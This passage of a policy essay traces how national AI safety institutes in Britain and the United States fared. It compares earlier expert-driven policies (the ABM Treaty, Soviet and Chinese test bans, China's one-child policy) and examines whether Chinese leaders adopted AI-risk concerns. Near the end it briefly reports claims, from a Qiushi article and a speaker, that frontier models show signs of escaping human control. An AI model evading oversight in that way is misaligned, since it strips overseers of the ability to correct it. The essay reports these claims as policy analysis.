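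The institute had already survived a change of governing party in July 2024. Clifford, whom both parties trusted, helped because he also worked for the new Labour government. He wrote its AI Opportunities Action Plan, which was mostly a programme for economic growth, and recommended continued support for the institute, presenting safety testing as part of growth policy.

Kelly left the American institute in February 2025 and later joined Anthropic. In June the institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Stanciuc (2026), in *Head of America’s AI safety agency resigns after three months*, reports that the new name shifted the emphasis away from safety and came with a wider effort to loosen federal oversight. The centre kept testing models, including Chinese ones. In September 2025 it reported that DeepSeek's models performed worse and were less secure than their American rivals,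 which an administration competing with China could readily use.

The centre's decline became obvious in 2026. In April its new director lost his job within days. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after about three months, and NIST's director, Arvind Raman, became acting head (Bennet, 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*). The centre also stopped publishing its research, and in August Congress began asking why.

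By November the US centre for AI safety had a third name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. Lawler (2026), in *Trump and CEOs try to shed AI's toxic branding*, connects the administration's preferred term to an effort to change how the public sees AI. Two former officials said the centre's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). Critics worry that political appointees could soften its findings, while others think closeness to the president might bring it more attention and money. The centre receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget.

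Members of the international network met in San Diego in December 2025 and renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Britain became its coordinator, according to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. All ten founding members remained, including the United States, Singapore and Kenya. India was not one of them. The new name contains neither "safety" nor "institute", so it suits both an American administration that dislikes the word "safety" and members that never set up an institute.

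Shared software may connect these bodies more reliably than the network's name does. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) reports that several other national institutes and evaluators in the United States use Inspect. Evaluators who run the same code have adopted a specific British method. In Weyland's terms, that method is a model, whereas "AI safety" is a principle that governments can endorse in many senses.

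Britain's institute also depended on decisions in Washington. In September 2026 the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give the institute new models before American agencies had finished their own reviews. The White House wanted to ensure the systems were secure before companies shared them with partners, according to Deccan Chronicle's *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026). It dropped the request in October, as The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026) reported. The interruption lasted 17 days by Cavanaugh and Camilleri's count.

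The British government could do little about it, because the institute relies on the companies' goodwill. Cavanaugh and Camilleri, who consider the institute highly effective, want it to depend less on early access. They suggest that it help British testing firms meet common standards and do more research on verification, or ways to check what AI developers and systems are doing. This would make the institute more useful in Britain, but it would not replace access to dangerous models before their public release.

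The institute has nevertheless kept working as its leaders changed. In September 2026 Leung gave up both of her full-time posts for personal reasons and became the institute's vice-chair, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). By then Andy Burnham was prime minister, the third to oversee the institute. At the end of November its directors, Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, published a *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026). De Zoete was involved early on, as Sunak's AI adviser in 2023. The AI Security Institute was also still producing new measurements, and reported that leading open models performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier.

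| Government | Who carried the idea | Tie to government | What it built | What changed on the way | Latest position |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | Fu Ying, Andrew Yao, Xue Lan, Zeng Yi | Former diplomat and senior academics | A network of existing institutions | Diplomacy came before testing | Active abroad, with no known staff or budget of its own |
| United Kingdom | Ian Hogarth, Matt Clifford, Jade Leung | Posts with access to the prime minister | A state institute with its own researchers | Testing stayed, slowing down did not | Working, but dependent on voluntary access |
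| United States | Elizabeth Kelly, Paul Christiano | White House aide and outside expert | A small centre at NIST | Standards and innovation replaced safety | No permanent head, and no longer publishing research |
| Singapore | Officials and university researchers | Already working for or with the state | An institute in an existing university centre | More attention to language and culture | Still in the network at its December 2025 renaming |
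| India | Ministry officials, with academics such as Balaraman Ravindran | Ministers and official committees | A distributed institute | Bias, deepfakes and local needs came first | Outside the network in December 2025 |
| Kenya | Philip Thigo | Presidential envoy | A seat in the network and a national strategy | Access and representation came first | In the network in December 2025, and later on WAICO's list |

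An AI safety institute with a permanent host can survive its founders' departure, but it is more likely to continue their work if it also has its own technical staff and a substantial budget. Britain and the United States both placed their institutes inside a government department. The British institute has outlasted the prime minister who created it and still publishes research, while the American one remains at NIST but has lost much of its public role. Funding partly reflects political support, so it cannot fully explain the difference, but Britain's early spending left later ministers with a working institute that they would have had to decide to dismantle.

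## What do earlier transfers of expert ideas show?

The first AI safety institutes are only three years old, so it is too early to judge whether the ideas behind them were sound, but the outcomes of some older transfers are known. In the 1960s American scientists told Soviet colleagues that defences against nuclear missiles were dangerous, and in 1972 the two governments agreed to restrict such defences. Chinese weapons scientists and diplomats studied arms control with foreigners in the years before China stopped testing nuclear weapons in 1996. Around 1980 a Chinese missile scientist used population models he had come across in Europe to argue for the one-child policy, which did enormous harm.

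### The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty

In the 1950s most people who wanted to reduce the nuclear danger talked about disarmament, meaning fewer weapons or none. A group of American physicists, economists and strategists proposed a more modest idea called arms control, in which two enemies could keep their nuclear weapons but agree to avoid the kinds that made war more likely. Emanuel Adler's *The emergence of cooperation* (1992) traces how this idea reached the Soviet Union and became the basis of the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972.

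The treaty rested on the surprising claim that a defence can be dangerous. Suppose that two rivals have 1,000 missiles each, and one of them builds interceptors that can stop 100. The interceptors are almost useless against a full attack, because 900 missiles get through. But if their owner strikes first and destroys 900 of the rival's missiles on the ground, the interceptors can stop the 100 that remain. In a crisis, this tempts the owner to attack first. The rival knows this and is tempted to fire before it loses its missiles. In calmer times, the rival will probably build more missiles.

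Some of the Americans reached this view after trying to design defences. Jerome Wiesner, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, was staff director of a 1957 government study on protecting the country from nuclear attack. He later wrote that the work had convinced him it wasn't feasible to protect the American people in a global nuclear war. He then joined the President's Science Advisory Committee, whose members had regular access to Dwight Eisenhower. The economist Thomas Schelling supplied much of the theory.

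Adler describes these people as several factions with enough common ground to oppose shared rivals, such as strategists who thought a nuclear war could be fought and won. Some of the scientists preferred disarmament but accepted arms control as a temporary measure.

Ideas reached Moscow partly through the Pugwash conferences, where scientists from both sides of the Cold War had met since 1957. At the 1964 conference in India, Jack Ruina, who had run the Pentagon's advanced research agency, and the physicist Murray Gell-Mann presented the case against missile defences. Neither their Soviet colleagues nor the Soviet government was convinced. When the American defence secretary made a similar argument to Premier Alexei Kosygin in 1967, Kosygin replied that defence was moral and attack was not. Five years later the Soviet Union signed a treaty limiting each country to two defended sites, with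 at most 100 interceptors at each.

Adler argues persuasively that the idea came from American specialists, since they had worked out the reasoning long before Soviet officials accepted it. It is harder to say why the Soviet government changed its mind. The system it was building around Moscow could not have stopped a large attack, and its leaders had reason to fear that the Americans would build a better one. They could have wanted the treaty for these reasons while still believing that defence was moral. Soviet officials also heard the experts' theory from American diplomats as well as from scientists because, as Adler emphasizes, the American government chose it as its basis for negotiation.

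### Velikhov's access to Gorbachev

Soviet scientists had less freedom than their American colleagues to attend such meetings. In January 1960 Joseph Rotblat, who ran Pugwash, wrote to a Soviet academician proposing a conference in Geneva that might settle technical disagreements in the official nuclear test ban talks. The president of the Soviet Academy of Sciences then asked the Communist Party's Central Committee for permission to send a delegation, and the party's Secretariat considered the request on 23 February. The political scientist Matthew Evangelista found the letters in the party's archive and cites them in *The paradox of state strength* (1995). The letters show that attending a conference was no sign of independence from the state, and that the party's leadership knew what the scientists were discussing abroad.

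Evangelista's *Unarmed Forces* (1999) covers how such contacts influenced Soviet and later Russian policy, from Nikita Khrushchev's time to the first years after the Soviet Union's collapse. The most successful scientist in his account is Yevgeny Velikhov, a physicist and vice-president of the Academy of Sciences. Velikhov had worked with American scientists for years and became an adviser to Mikhail Gorbachev, who took power in March 1985.

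That August Gorbachev suspended nuclear tests and invited the United States to do the same. American officials objected that nobody could be sure of detecting a secret Soviet test. In 1986 Velikhov helped an American environmental group, the Natural Resources Defense Council, install earthquake sensors near the main Soviet test site in Kazakhstan. The United States kept testing, and the Soviet Union resumed in February 1987. But by allowing the sensors after decades of resisting foreign inspectors, the Soviet government had shown that it would accept monitoring on its own territory, which made a test ban easier to defend.

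Velikhov also worked on the Soviet response to the Strategic Defense Initiative, the space-based missile defence that Ronald Reagan proposed in March 1983. He helped to set up a committee of Soviet scientists against the nuclear threat, which began discussions with American critics of the programme that year. The Soviet leader Yuri Andropov condemned the plan in *Pravda* within four days of Reagan's speech, so the scientists cannot have originated Soviet opposition. They contributed to the choice of response by arguing that cheap countermeasures such as decoys would defeat the American system, so the Soviet Union did not need an expensive one of its own. In February 1987 Gorbachev dropped his demand that the United States restrict the programme before the two countries could agree on medium-range missiles, and they signed that agreement in December.

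Evangelista explains Velikhov's success by the structure of the Soviet state. An American scientist can approach the president, members of Congress or the press, but opponents can do the same, so the scientist needs a broad coalition. Few Soviet scientists could reach the general secretary, but once he agreed with one of them, he could order the ministries to act. After 1989 the system became more open, and supporters of disarmament were freer to campaign but less successful at getting their policies carried out. This is the paradox in the title of Evangelista's 1995 article.

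Many people instead credit Reagan's military build-up with changing Soviet policy. Herbert Abrams (2001), reviewing *Unarmed Forces* for *Physics Today*, called this part of a "conservative mythology", but he had helped to found one of the organizations in the book and was hardly neutral. The best reply is Evangelista's choice of cases, which includes failures. *Unarmed Forces* has chapters on nuclear testing, conventional forces and missile defence under each of Khrushchev, Leonid Brezhnev and Gorbachev. Pugwash existed under all three leaders, but Brezhnev signed the ABM Treaty and did not stop nuclear tests, so contacts with foreign scientists were not enough on their own. The comparison cannot fully separate Velikhov's influence from Gorbachev's own views, because a leader who already wanted to end the arms race would have chosen advisers who agreed with him.

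### China's arms control experts

Chinese officials had long dismissed arms control as a way for the superpowers to preserve their lead. China had few arms control specialists when it joined the main disarmament negotiations in Geneva in 1980. *Rebuilding Bilateral Consensus* (Medeiros, 2001) dates discussions with American officials to the early 1980s. Chinese physicists began to meet foreign scientists, and some later worked at American universities. Sun Xiangli, from a Chinese nuclear weapons institute, wrote a study of the test ban at Stanford. So did Zou Yunhua, a military officer who had served on China's negotiating team in Geneva.

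The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, negotiated from 1994 to 1996, was a test of how much influence these people had. A ban would be a greater sacrifice for China than for the United States, because China's designers had data from only 45 nuclear tests, carried out between 1964 and 1996, while the United States had carried out more than a thousand. Gill and Medeiros, in *Foreign and Domestic Influences on China's Arms Control and Nonproliferation Policies*, consider the treaty the first time that China agreed in multilateral talks to a verifiable limit on its own weapons. Eric Arnett, of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, called China's acceptance a watershed in its arms control policy.

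Chinese officials disagreed about the treaty. Military officers and weapons scientists did not oppose it in principle but said China was not technically ready. They worried that the United States might build missile defences, and that its well-funded laboratories could maintain American warheads without further tests. The foreign ministry replied that China's image as a responsible power was at stake. It also argued that the treaty would create peaceful conditions for economic growth and encourage the United States and Russia to disarm further. Sha Zukang, China's disarmament ambassador, was especially active in making this case to military leaders. The two sides were not strictly military and civilian, since Zou had written in January 1994 that a test ban was "an inevitable development".

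Foreign governments were also pressing China. After France's last test in January 1996, China was the only country still testing. Japan had frozen its grant aid in protest the year before, and Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan and Uzbekistan complained about possible contamination from the Chinese test site. China carried out its last test on 29 July 1996, announced a moratorium the same day and signed the treaty in September.

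The leaders sided with the foreign ministry, but Gill and Medeiros found that the public reasons were about China's national interests and showed little sign of a new belief in cooperative security. Zou's CISAC paper, *China and the CTBT Negotiations*, also connects the decision to economic development and to China's long-standing support for abolishing nuclear weapons. A year later, while other parts of the government were shrinking, the foreign ministry created an arms control department, which gave permanent posts to specialists who had previously needed an invitation to join the debate.

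### Did China learn or adapt?

In *Learning Versus Adaptation* (1996), the Harvard political scientist Alastair Iain Johnston asked why China was participating more in arms control. He defined learning as a change in officials' basic beliefs about security, such as coming to think that a rival's safety can add to their own. In adaptation, a government keeps its old beliefs and goals but changes tactics because its incentives have changed. Johnston leaned toward adaptation in the article, which was published before China signed the test ban.

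Either learning or adaptation can lead a state to sign a treaty, so researchers need other evidence to tell them apart. Most of the evidence below comes from Gill and Medeiros.

| What to look at | If China had learned | If China had adapted | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arguments among Chinese officials | Arms races endanger everyone, including China | Refusal would cost China status, aid or trade | Mostly status and economic growth, with some mention of wider disarmament |
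| The period before the ban | Restraint, even while tests were still legal | As many useful tests as possible | Six tests in 25 months, more than double the usual rate |
| Gaps in an agreement | Officials respect its purpose | Officials use the gaps | After promising in 1988 not to sell Iran a type of anti-ship missile, China helped Iran to make its own version |
| Related subjects | The new beliefs spread to them | Each concession needs its own pressure | Mixed: China published defence white papers but stopped reporting its arms trade to the UN in a dispute over Taiwan |
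| Later behaviour | Restraint continues when pressure falls | Restraint weakens | No announced nuclear test after July 1996, though other major powers had also stopped |

The record up to 2000, particularly the hurried tests and the missile sales, favours adaptation. The white papers are the best evidence against this. Military officers led the team that drafted the 1998 white paper on national defence, although the armed forces had traditionally regarded secrecy as a form of deterrence. But Gill and Medeiros also credit the promotion of younger officers, so the policy may have changed because new people took over, without anyone changing their mind.

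Johnston's later *Social States* examines three ways in which regular contact with foreign diplomats can change officials' behaviour. Officials may mimic the procedures of a group they have just joined, because this is the easiest way to function in it. They may respond to social influence, because they want the group's approval or fear its criticism. Or others may persuade them, which changes what they believe. Only persuasion is learning in the earlier sense. Johnston explains China's decision on the test ban mainly by social influence, since China did not want to be the country that wrecked a treaty most of the developing world supported. Mimicking and social influence can still produce lasting commitments, so a government that has adapted without changing its beliefs will not necessarily change back.

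Johnston's original question also treats China as if it had a single mind. A diplomat in Geneva may come to believe in arms control and still tell generals in Beijing only that signing will improve China's image, because that argument is more likely to work. In that case the diplomat has learned, while the government has only adapted. Official statements would look the same if the diplomat had learned nothing. To tell the difference, a researcher would need private papers, or a case in which the diplomat kept supporting arms control after doing so had become bad for the diplomat's career.

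Chinese experts may know American arms control theory well and still have good reasons to reject parts of it, so their disagreement is not evidence that they failed to learn it. *Keeping Pace with the Times*, an article in *International Security*, describes a Chinese arms control tradition distinct from the theory that grew out of US-Soviet experience.

### Song Jian's population model

Song Jian was an expert in control theory, the mathematics of steering a system such as a missile toward a target. He had studied in Moscow in the 1950s and worked in the ministry that built China's missiles. On a trip to Helsinki for a congress of control engineers in 1978, he learned that Europeans were applying similar methods to population, influenced by *The Limits to Growth* (1972), a computer study that predicted economic collapse if growth continued. He also read a 1972 British manifesto that called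 for cutting Britain's population roughly in half. Song later wrote that he was "extremely excited" by these documents. The American anthropologist Susan Greenhalgh reconstructed what happened next in *Missile Science, Population Science* (2005) and *Just One Child* (2008).

At home, Song and a few colleagues built a model from two equations. Let *p(a, t)* be the number of people of age *a* at time *t*, and *μ(a, t)* their death rate. Leaving migration aside, the first equation is:

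∂p/∂t + ∂p/∂a = −μ(a, t) · p(a, t)

In other words, everyone gets a year older each year, except those who die. The second equation gives the number of births:

p(0, t) = β(t) · ∫ k(a, t) · h(a, t) · p(a, t) da

Here *k* is the share of people of each age who are women, *h* describes how births are spread over a woman's life, and *β* is the average number of children per woman. Song treated *β* as an engineer treats a rudder setting. The task was to find how *β* would have to change over time to reach a target population.

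The model projected that China would have more than 4 billion people by 2080 if women continued to have three children on average. If they had only one child from 1985, the population would peak at a little over 1 billion early in the twenty-first century and fall to about 370 million by 2080. The team also estimated that the ideal population in a hundred years would be 650 to 700 million. Together, these figures made a limit of one child per couple look mathematically necessary.

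The equations themselves are sound, and demographers use similar ones. The trouble lay in what Song assumed when he used them:

- The state could set *β*. The model had no place for couples who hid a pregnancy, bribed an official or resisted, or for the force that officials would use against them.
- The share of girls among newborns would stay normal. A family that wanted a son and could have only one child had a strong reason to abort or abandon a daughter.
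- Fertility would stay high without a strict rule. In fact it had already fallen from nearly six children per woman in 1970 to fewer than three by the end of the decade.
- Someone could calculate an ideal population a century ahead. The estimate depended on guesses about future farming, water supplies and technology.
- A shrinking population would bring few costs. With one child per woman, each generation is about half the size of the last, so one grandchild may eventually have two parents and four grandparents to support.

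The data were weak too, because China had not held a census since 1964. By the late 1970s, Western economists had severely criticized *The Limits to Growth* for its assumptions, especially its neglect of new technology and rising prices. Greenhalgh notes that the method reached China without this criticism.

### Why few people challenged him

Chinese social scientists objected to a one-child rule. At a conference in Chengdu in December 1979, Liang Zhongtang, a teacher at a party school in Shanxi province, warned that it would be cruel to peasants, who depended on sons in old age. He proposed allowing two children, born several years apart. He argued from his knowledge of village life, while Song had computer projections for the next hundred years.

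Greenhalgh attributes Song's advantage largely to his background. The missile programme had protected its scientists during the Cultural Revolution, when many other scholars were persecuted. It also gave Song access to powerful computers while his opponents worked with hand calculators. He had the support of Qian Xuesen, the founder of the missile programme and perhaps the most admired scientist in the country. Deng Xiaoping's new leadership wanted to base policy on science, by which it mostly meant natural science and engineering. Demography, by contrast, had barely existed as a discipline since the late 1950s, when the party attacked the economist Ma Yinchu for recommending birth control. Most people who understood Chinese families could not follow Song's mathematics, and they had reason to be afraid of contradicting him.

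Song's allies passed the projections to senior officials, and the *People's Daily* published them in March 1980. On 25 September the Central Committee issued an open letter asking members of the party and its youth league to have only one child.

### The harm

Local officials had birth quotas, and many used force to meet them. In 1983 alone, doctors carried out about 20 million sterilizations and 14 million abortions, many of them on people who had not freely agreed. The government relaxed the rule from 1984 and later let many rural couples have a second child if their first was a girl. By the middle of the 2000s, about 120 boys were born for every 100 girls, when about 105 is normal. Son preference and cheap ultrasound scans caused similar imbalances in countries without such a policy, but the limit on births made China's worse. The 2010 census found 13 million people without household registration,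 many of them children born outside the rules, who had difficulty getting schooling and health care.

Much of this brought little demographic benefit. *Challenging Myths About China's One-Child Policy* (Martin Whyte, Wang Feng and Yong Cai, 2015) calculates that up to three-quarters of the fall in fertility since 1970 happened before the policy began, and attributes most of the later fall to economic development. From 1985 Liang was able to try his two-child proposal in Yicheng, a rural county in Shanxi, and its population grew no faster than the country's. The national government allowed all couples two children from 2016 and three from 2021, but births kept falling.

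### How much was due to Song?

Even Liang, who opposed Song, thinks Greenhalgh gives Song too much credit. The dates support Liang. In October 1978 the party's leaders approved the slogan that one child was best and two the most. In the summer of 1979 Chen Yun, one of the most senior leaders, suggested allowing only one. That August Chen Muhua, the vice-premier in charge of birth planning, publicly set a goal of zero population growth by 2000. Song's projections reached the Chengdu conference four months later. Tyrene White's *China's Longest Campaign* (2006) traces the policy further back, to the party's older ambition to plan births as it planned the production of grain and steel.

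Greenhalgh accepts that the leaders already wanted drastic limits, but she argues that Song turned a policy of encouraging one child into one of demanding it from nearly everyone, and made the alternatives look unscientific. Her interviews with many of the participants are valuable evidence about a secretive decision. But Song's team had long been proud of its work, so its members may have overstated their role.

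Even without Song, China would almost certainly have restricted births severely. It might also have adopted a one-child rule, because far more powerful leaders had already proposed one. Song most plausibly influenced how widely the rule applied and how long officials defended it. He later became a state councillor and headed the national science commission, so anyone who criticized his model would also have been criticizing a senior official.

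### Comparing the cases

The tests of timing, access, distinctive content and likely alternatives give a different result for each decision.

| Test | ABM Treaty, 1972 | Soviet test moratorium, 1985 | China's signature of the test ban, 1996 | One-child policy, 1980 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Did the experts argue for it first? | Yes, by at least eight years | Yes, but Soviet leaders had also proposed test bans since the 1950s | Unclear, because China had accepted a 1996 deadline by October 1993 | Not for the basic idea |
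| Did they reach the people who decided? | Yes, alongside American diplomats | Yes, through Velikhov | Yes, through the foreign ministry | Yes, through Song's patrons |
| Is there content that points to them? | The argument that defences are dangerous | The American sensors in Kazakhstan | Little | The hundred-year projections |
| What was likely without them? | Perhaps a treaty to save money | Perhaps a pause, but without American monitors | Probably a signature under foreign pressure | Severe limits, perhaps less uniform |

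In each case the experts' effect is easier to see in the details of the policy than in the decision to have one. Velikhov, Song and many of the American and Chinese arms controllers had standing at home because they had worked on weapons or at the institutes that designed them, so opponents could not easily dismiss them as naive or disloyal. Velikhov and Song also offered leaders something they already wanted. Velikhov offered an end to an expensive arms race, and Song offered faster economic growth per person.

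Experts' persuasiveness has little to do with whether they are right. Haydn Belfield's *Activism by the AI Community* (2020) uses five conditions from Mai'a Cross to explain when expert communities persuade governments. They succeed when the issue is uncertain and prominent, when they can reach decision-makers, when they have respected quantitative data and goals that fit existing institutions, when they get involved early or in a technical phase, and when they are more credible and united than their rivals. Belfield judged that these conditions mostly favoured AI researchers. All five also favoured Song in 1980, with disastrous results.

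Belfield mentions doubts that researchers concerned about military AI are united enough to match the influence of the experts behind the ABM Treaty. But Adler describes those experts as a coalition of factions, so complete agreement may be unnecessary. Disagreement may even help, because people who share a goal but distrust each other's reasoning are likely to find mistakes that outsiders would miss.

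The arms controllers faced much better-equipped critics than Song did. Soviet scientists could check the American argument about missile defences, and they spent years disputing it. In China, the weapons laboratories could tell the leadership what the country would lose under a test ban. Almost nobody in the government that received Song's model had both the training and the political safety to challenge it. The people who would suffer the consequences, mainly rural women, had no part in the debate.

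Governments could also reverse the arms control decisions more easily than the effects of the one-child policy. Gorbachev resumed nuclear testing after an eighteen-month pause, and the United States left the ABM Treaty in 2002 after giving six months' notice. Ending the one-child policy could not undo sterilizations or bring back the girls missing from a generation.

Even the ABM Treaty was not an obvious success. Its supporters had expected limits on defences to reduce the pressure to build more nuclear warheads, but both countries added thousands after signing it. Supporters can reply that the build-up would have been larger without the treaty, while critics say it left both populations unprotected for nothing. Soviet leaders accepted a rule based on an American theory, but the theory's prediction about the arms race is still disputed.

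## Did these experts change Chinese policy, or did the state use them?

By late 2026 Chinese leaders were describing the dangers of AI in terms that a few scientists had used for years. Xi Jinping spoke in July about the risk of losing control of AI, and in November the party's theory journal published a warning that AI might threaten human survival. The experts probably contributed to this change in language. There is much less evidence that they changed the law. As of early December, China seems to have had no binding rule designed to prevent an AI catastrophe.

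The state may have used the experts and also learned from them. A government can send a famous scientist abroad because it wants a respectable delegate, and its officials may still pick up ideas from him when he comes home. Judging the experts' influence means estimating how policy would have differed without them, which depends on what else was pushing officials in the same direction.

### Four explanations

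| Explanation | What one would expect to see | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Persuasion: experts changed what leaders believe | Leaders repeat the experts' specific fears to Chinese audiences and accept real costs to reduce the danger | Warnings with no costly measures behind them |
| Diplomacy: the state wanted a seat in international talks | New bodies and statements aimed at foreigners, with little effect at home | Growing attention at home after foreign governments lose interest |
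| Nearness to the frontier: Chinese models became capable enough to be dangerous | Concern rises with the models' abilities, and officials without foreign contacts share it | Official concern before Chinese models were strong |
| Imitation: China copied other powers | China adopts the same forms soon after others do, whatever their results | China continues after the others stop |

Persuasion is the hardest to establish, because leaders can express a worry that they don't feel. *How China became climate-pilled* (Chan, 2026) suggests a way to test for it, using climate policy as a comparison. China imports a lot of oil and gas, so it had reason to build wind turbines and electric cars even if its leaders cared nothing about the climate. But it has plenty of coal, and a government that cared only about energy security would not work so hard to burn less of it. Chan concludes that the leaders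 really believe in climate change.

The AI equivalent of giving up coal would be a sacrifice that diplomacy, censorship and industrial policy cannot explain, such as withholding a leading Chinese model because it could help someone make a pathogen.

### The April 2025 Politburo session

Singer and colleagues found their best evidence for persuasion in the Politburo's second study session on AI, held in April 2025, two months after CnAISDA launched. In the official summary, the leaders warned of "unprecedented risks and challenges" and called for systems of "technical monitoring, risk warning, and emergency response". Singer and colleagues took these specific mechanisms and the timing as a sign that the association's experts might be influencing the leadership. In March, China's ambassador to Washington, Xie Feng, had also warned that AI could open Pandora's box.

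The lecturer was Zheng Nanning, a former president of Xi'an Jiaotong University. He was not one of the four policy entrepreneurs behind CnAISDA. That July he told the World AI Conference that AI was beginning to improve itself and that, once it ran its own training, it could "exceed the boundaries of human forecasts and control". He also expected that countries and companies rushing to deploy AI would weaken human oversight. Concordia AI considered the speech notable because of his access to the Politburo, but he devoted only one slide to safety and had not previously spoken in public about frontier risks.

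Zheng's warning came three months after his lecture, which creates the same difficulty as Gao Wen's 2018 lecture. He may have given the Politburo the same warning in April, or he may have taken up the subject afterwards because the leaders had shown an interest in it.

The wording of the summary isn't evidence of AI experts' influence either. Monitoring, early warning and emergency response are standard stages in Chinese disaster policy, and the Emergency Response Law of 2007 has chapters on them. An official who had never met Andrew Yao could have applied this formula to AI. Applying it was still a change, because the rules of 2021 to 2023 treat AI mainly as a source of harmful content, while the formula treats it as a possible cause of sudden emergencies. The party had moved in this direction in July 2024, when the Third Plenum discussed AI alongside pandemics.

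Xi used much the same formula in July 2026, as did TC260 in September and the party's theory journal in November. These later texts add little evidence of separate influence, since Chinese officials normally repeat what the leaders have approved.

### Xi's speech and the *Qiushi* article

Xi opened the World AI Conference in Shanghai on 17 July 2026, his first appearance there in person. Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies in Berlin, one of five specialists DigiChina asked to comment, identified the speech as his first known mention of loss of control, or *shikong*, as a risk of AI in particular. He had raised the danger at a Politburo session in January, but only in relation to future technologies in general. The January session may be better evidence of what he believes, because he was speaking to Chinese officials and had no foreign delegates to impress.

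Xiaomeng Lu, of the consultancy Eurasia Group, noticed that Xi gave a prominent place to AI's "inherent and secondary" risks and to the need for early warning, whereas leaders used to mention safety near the end of their remarks, often in a brief list with other topics. Xi had also discussed AI safety at some length at a national science conference a few days earlier.

Xi's phrase "inherent and secondary" may have come from specialists' work. TC260's safety framework also separates risks inherent in the technology from others, and its Chinese term for "derivative" risks, *yansheng*, is the word Xi used for "secondary". The framework's drafters had made preventing *shikong* a governing principle ten months before the speech. Xi's speechwriters had probably read the framework or something based on it. This route from a technical committee to the top leader is easier to document than a private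 conversation between Xi and Yao. But the words are fairly ordinary, and the internet regulator, which guides TC260, could have supplied them to both the committee and the speechwriters.

Several experts had access to senior officials or party media before the speech. In July 2025 Yao and Geoffrey Hinton met Chen Jining, Shanghai's party secretary and a Politburo member. Chen was once president of Tsinghua University, where Yao works. The official summary mentions balancing development with safety but no particular risk. In January 2026 the party's main newspaper, *People's Daily*, published a dialogue with Zeng Yi about why the world was paying attention to superintelligent AI.

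Arcesati doubts that Xi was thinking of the same danger as foreign AI safety researchers. The day before he spoke, the party's theory journal published an essay with a broader idea of human control, which included preserving people's judgement and power. In that sense, a student who lets a chatbot do all her thinking is losing control of AI, even if the chatbot does exactly what she asks.

The journal, *Qiushi*, was much more explicit on 16 November, in an article on the challenges of governing AI globally published under the name Qing Yuan (2026). The article said that frontier models already showed signs of escaping human constraints. It also said that in an "intelligence explosion", AI might develop goals at odds with human expectations and even threaten human survival. According to *Trump on superintelligence*, a LessWrong forum post by jacquesthibs (2026), Matt Sheehan called this the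 strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative outlet. *Qiushi*'s website repeated the passage on 27 November, which suggests that the editors stood by it.

The idea of an intelligence explosion comes from abroad. The British mathematician I. J. Good described it in 1965, and AI safety researchers have discussed it since. This makes the article better evidence of foreign influence than another call for "controllable" AI would be. However, jacquesthibs notes that some Chinese readers understand the term more loosely, as a burst of intelligence. Some also regard the article as the journal's own view rather than a change of policy.

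Qing Yuan's recommendations are mild. It asks for red lines, monitoring and continued human control, but no slowdown. It says countries should begin by cooperating on less sensitive matters, such as climate warnings and disaster relief. This is a sensible way for rivals to build trust, but an odd place to start for anyone who thinks the danger is close.

Writers on other subjects have picked up the vocabulary too. Three days after the *Qiushi* article, two scholars mentioned preventing loss of control in a *Guangming Daily* essay about the digital divide. The essay opened with a quotation from Xi's speech. Counting mentions of *shikong* would therefore overestimate how many Chinese officials and scholars worry about loss of control.

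### The refusal to slow down

In September 2026 Dario Amodei of Anthropic proposed a "worldwide pacing of the frontier", which he said would require China's cooperation. His rivals Sam Altman and Elon Musk agreed with him, but China dismissed the talk of danger as "fearmongering", as The Straits Times' *AI Armageddon looks different from China* (2026) reported.

This is strong evidence that the leaders had not accepted the experts' most demanding proposal. Yao and Xue had publicly supported letting governments halt the development of dangerous models. Chinese officials could have treated a slowdown as negotiable and answered Amodei with their own conditions, such as an end to American chip controls.

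The refusal is weaker evidence of whether they believe in the danger, because the proposal came from an American company whose chief executive had also warned against a Chinese lead. Lian Jye Su, of the research firm Omdia, called AI a "core sovereignty capability" for Beijing and said that China would not accept a pause shaped by American firms, according to The News International's *Does China agrees with US AI safety fears?* (2026). Trump refused as well. Before the September summit, he wrote that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China felt the same, as Lee reports.

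Chinese media could still discuss a slowdown. In October a Shanghai news site interviewed Nicolas Miailhe, a French campaigner for AI safety who was attending a forum near Beijing. He said the race had to slow down, which would require an agreement between China and the United States. The interview's headline, 澎湃新闻's *米埃勒：AI若有20%的概率毁灭人类，我们该怎么办？* (2026), translates as "Miailhe: If AI has a 20 percent chance of destroying humanity, what should we do?" Miailhe also praised China's new safety framework. A foreign expert's praise can be useful to the state even when the expert also brings an unwelcome idea to Chinese readers.

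### Political security first

The minister of state security, Chen Yixin, published an essay the day before the foreign ministry's rebuke. The essay warned about advanced American models and described six categories of AI risk, beginning with political security. Chen wrote that hostile forces could use fake video and automated accounts for "public-opinion warfare", and that a convincing forgery of a senior leader could spread quickly and cause unrest. He proposed stronger party leadership, tighter control of data and online information, better monitoring and more Chinese technology.

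A minister responsible for political security would naturally put political security first, so the essay is weak evidence of what Xi or the science ministry considers most urgent. It does show that a powerful agency can endorse AI *anquan* in full while giving little attention to the experts' main fear.

Lee uses this to argue more broadly that Americans weigh safety against speed, while the Chinese weigh control against speed. She works for the Special Competitive Studies Project, an American organization that wants the United States to win the technology race. In her account, the security ministry and the internet regulator want control of information, while the planning commission and the industry ministry want rapid adoption. The cabinet's "AI+" plan aims for the use of AI agents and new smart devices to exceed 70 percent by 2027 and 90 percent by 2030. The people who worry about frontier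 risks are mostly at the science ministry, at Shanghai AI Laboratory and in universities, and they have far less authority. Lee also found little sign in public military doctrine that the armed forces want restraint.

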